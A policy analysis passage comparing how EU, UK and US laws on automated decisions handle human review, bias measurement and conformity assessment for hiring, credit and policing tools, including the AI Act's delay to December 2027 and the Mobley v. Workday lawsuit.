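Police could run such tests on their reviewers, but none of the main rules on automated decisions in Europe, Britain or the United States requires them to. Some require a person to be involved, and others require someone to measure results. The European Union's AI Act requires some of both, but its duties for hiring, credit and policing tools do not start until December 2027.

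### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

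Green criticised restrictions of this kind as too easy to avoid. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities are meant to prevent this. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the score, even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise. By that reasoning, a company whose recruiters nearly always follow its CV-screening tool may be making automated decisions.

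It is hard to prove that human reviewers are approving a tool's recommendations without thinking. An audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have approved them without thinking. But if the tool was right 95% of the time, officers who checked every case carefully would also have agreed with it about that often. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to look at what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

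### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, so many of its duties fall on the provider, which in the hiring example is the vendor. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

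Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. But the article does not require anyone to show that reviewers notice biased recommendations, and Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will simply add a warning to the instructions. They argue that because the Act demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce automation bias and check whether those measures work.

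Even on that reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of review, for example by checking when reviewers approved decisions. If a recruiter approved 200 rejections at five-second intervals, the records would be strong evidence that she had not read the files.

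The article also mentions only one way review can fail, which is automation bias. The professionals in the European hiring experiment mostly ignored the tool and followed their own preferences, so a warning about automation bias would not have made them fairer. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act reflects a choice to tolerate human mistakes more readily than mistakes that hand control to a machine. That choice does not protect an applicant whom a biased recruiter rejects.

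The European Commission's *Article 26* text adds duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a supervisor who watches the tool and can intervene might be enough, without a recruiter approving every rejection.

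The Act is stricter about identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded images. If that rule had applied to Alvi Choudhury's arrest in Southampton, the police could have argued that they complied because officers had compared the pictures themselves.

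### Who measures bias, and who assesses the system

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documents must report the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is intended to be used on. But the Act sets no impact ratio or other measure that a system must meet, and Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law contains an equivalent of the four-fifths threshold.

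Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that this leaves companies unsure what fairness requires and exposes them to legal risk. They propose that companies use standard measures to audit themselves each year and publish the results on a public platform, and that an outside body check these audits. That would make results easier to compare, but a single compulsory threshold would cause its own problems, as an example in Laux and Ruschemeier's paper illustrates.

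In one example, a vendor promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest. An employer then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might reasonably decide the process was fair. EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics in such cases.

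For most high-risk systems, the provider itself carries out the assessment that the Act requires before sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* text allows this "internal control" for employment, education, credit and law enforcement tools, with no outside body involved. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documents and development process. An outside assessment is required only for some biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other areas.

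Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* text applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Amsterdam would have had to assess its welfare model, but an ordinary company that screens accountants would not have this duty. The assessment must identify the groups at risk and describe the human oversight, but it doesn't have to include a test of the reviewers.

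Providers can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it only checks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that such a system may still influence the people who use it. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the vendor of a CV-scoring tool probably cannot use it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that providers who use the exception must still register their systems. A New York employer, by contrast, can decide that its tool is exempt without telling anyone.

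### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for these areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The delay will last much longer for some tools. A system already on the market or in use before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that. An employer that starts using a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

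The amendment also makes bias easier to measure. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that permission to deployers, because their actions can cause bias too. An employer could use ethnicity data to compare how its tool and its recruiters treat different groups, but the amendment does not require this. Employers never needed this permission for data on sex or age, which the GDPR does not class as sensitive.

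### American states

Colorado has moved from preventing bias towards reviewing individual decisions. Its 2024 AI Act, which would have made it the first state with a broad law on high-risk AI, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

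Colorado's law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists hiring, promotion, pay and performance management among them. This is broader than "solely", so an employer can't escape the law just by having a recruiter make the final choice. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people can get human review only in some cases and that many industries are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

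Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for employment decisions. The act does not require employers to audit an AI tool or review its outputs.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require bias testing but give employers a reason to do it. A court may consider whether an employer tested its tool, how good and recent the test was, and how the employer responded. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.7 and did nothing would have a weaker defence than one that repaired the tool.

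Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. They exempt a system if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. To qualify, a company needs more than a nominal reviewer, but it does not have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

No general federal law requires private employers to review or audit hiring AI. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. His December 2025 order called for a national policy framework and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order repeals a statute, so states can still enforce their laws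 and applicants can still sue.

### Suing the vendor

The best-known of these lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

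In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the court treated Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy affecting them all. A joint claim helps applicants who could not have detected a pattern from their own rejections alone.

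Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, HR Dive reports. In June, she also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over records that outside auditors rarely see. The threat of damages also gives vendors a reason to test their products before anyone complains. But these rulings concern whether the claims can go ahead, not whether the software discriminated. Settling that second question can take years, which is too long for applicants who want a job this month.

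The lawsuit may also affect how employers describe human review. The more employers let Workday's software decide, the stronger the argument that Workday acted as their agent. Workday therefore has a reason to stress that recruiters make the decisions, whether or not they check the software's recommendations carefully.

### Britain's 2025 changes

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules give organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, as long as they give people information about the decision and let them give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

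Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not require evidence that a reviewer's involvement improves decisions, although ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful.

A British company can therefore reject the accountant automatically and offer her a human reviewer afterwards. That protects her if she complains, but it does little about bias across a whole group, as the earlier example of appeals showed.

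Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked matches before acting on them. The court considered this an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the duty.

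### The rules compared

| Rule | Is human review required? | Must anyone measure bias? | Who checks? | Does a bad result have consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually on request, if the decision is solely automated | No | Data protection authorities and courts | No pass mark, but fines for breaking the rule |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, but not of every output | Yes, mainly the provider, with no set measure | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | No pass mark, but fines for breaching duties |
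| UK Act of 2025 | On request, if the decision is solely automated | No | The ICO and courts | Only under separate equality law |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes, every year | An auditor, then the city | Only under other discrimination laws |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | On request, in some cases | No general duty | The attorney general | Only under other discrimination laws |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No | No | The state and courts | Yes, if the AI has a discriminatory effect |
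| California employment rules | No | No, but testing can count as evidence | The state and courts | Yes, if the employer discriminated |

### Where review is compulsory, and whether it has to work

Few of these rules require a person to examine each decision before it takes effect. The clearest one that does is the AI Act's two-person check on biometric identification, though it has an exception for police. More broadly, Article 14 of the Act bars providers from selling a high-risk system that nobody can override, even if every applicant would accept it.

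Elsewhere, an organisation can often skip advance review. Article 22 allows this on the basis of consent, a contract or a law, and British law now allows it more widely. Consent is a poor safeguard in hiring because applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chance of getting the job. Most of the American rules do not require advance review.

In Article 14 of the AI Act, European lawmakers describe human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. One practical reason for this order, according to the EDPS, is that an organisation may put less effort into testing a system if it expects its staff to catch the system's faults. Review can also come too late, as when police arrest someone because of a wrong match and release the person after checking it.

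Green objects that compulsory human review legitimises flawed tools. The AI Act partly addresses this by also requiring work on bias, but the provider does most of that work and assesses most of it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI. They think testing each oversight arrangement might be the best approach, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

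None of the rules in the table expressly requires evidence that reviewers catch biased outputs. In non-binding advice, the EDPS recommends regular outside audits of human oversight, including how heavily reviewers rely on the system. It also describes a method airports use to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays at unpredictable times, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them.

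An employer could adapt this by mixing invented applications into a recruiter's work. Suppose the employer assigns wrongly low scores to 50 well-qualified men and 50 equally qualified women, and the recruiter corrects the scores of 40 men but only 30 women. If she were equally likely to correct a man's score or a woman's, a gap that large would arise only about 4% of the time. At ten minutes per file, the test would take her about 17 hours, so cost is a weak excuse for skipping it if a large employer relies on human review as its main protection against bias.
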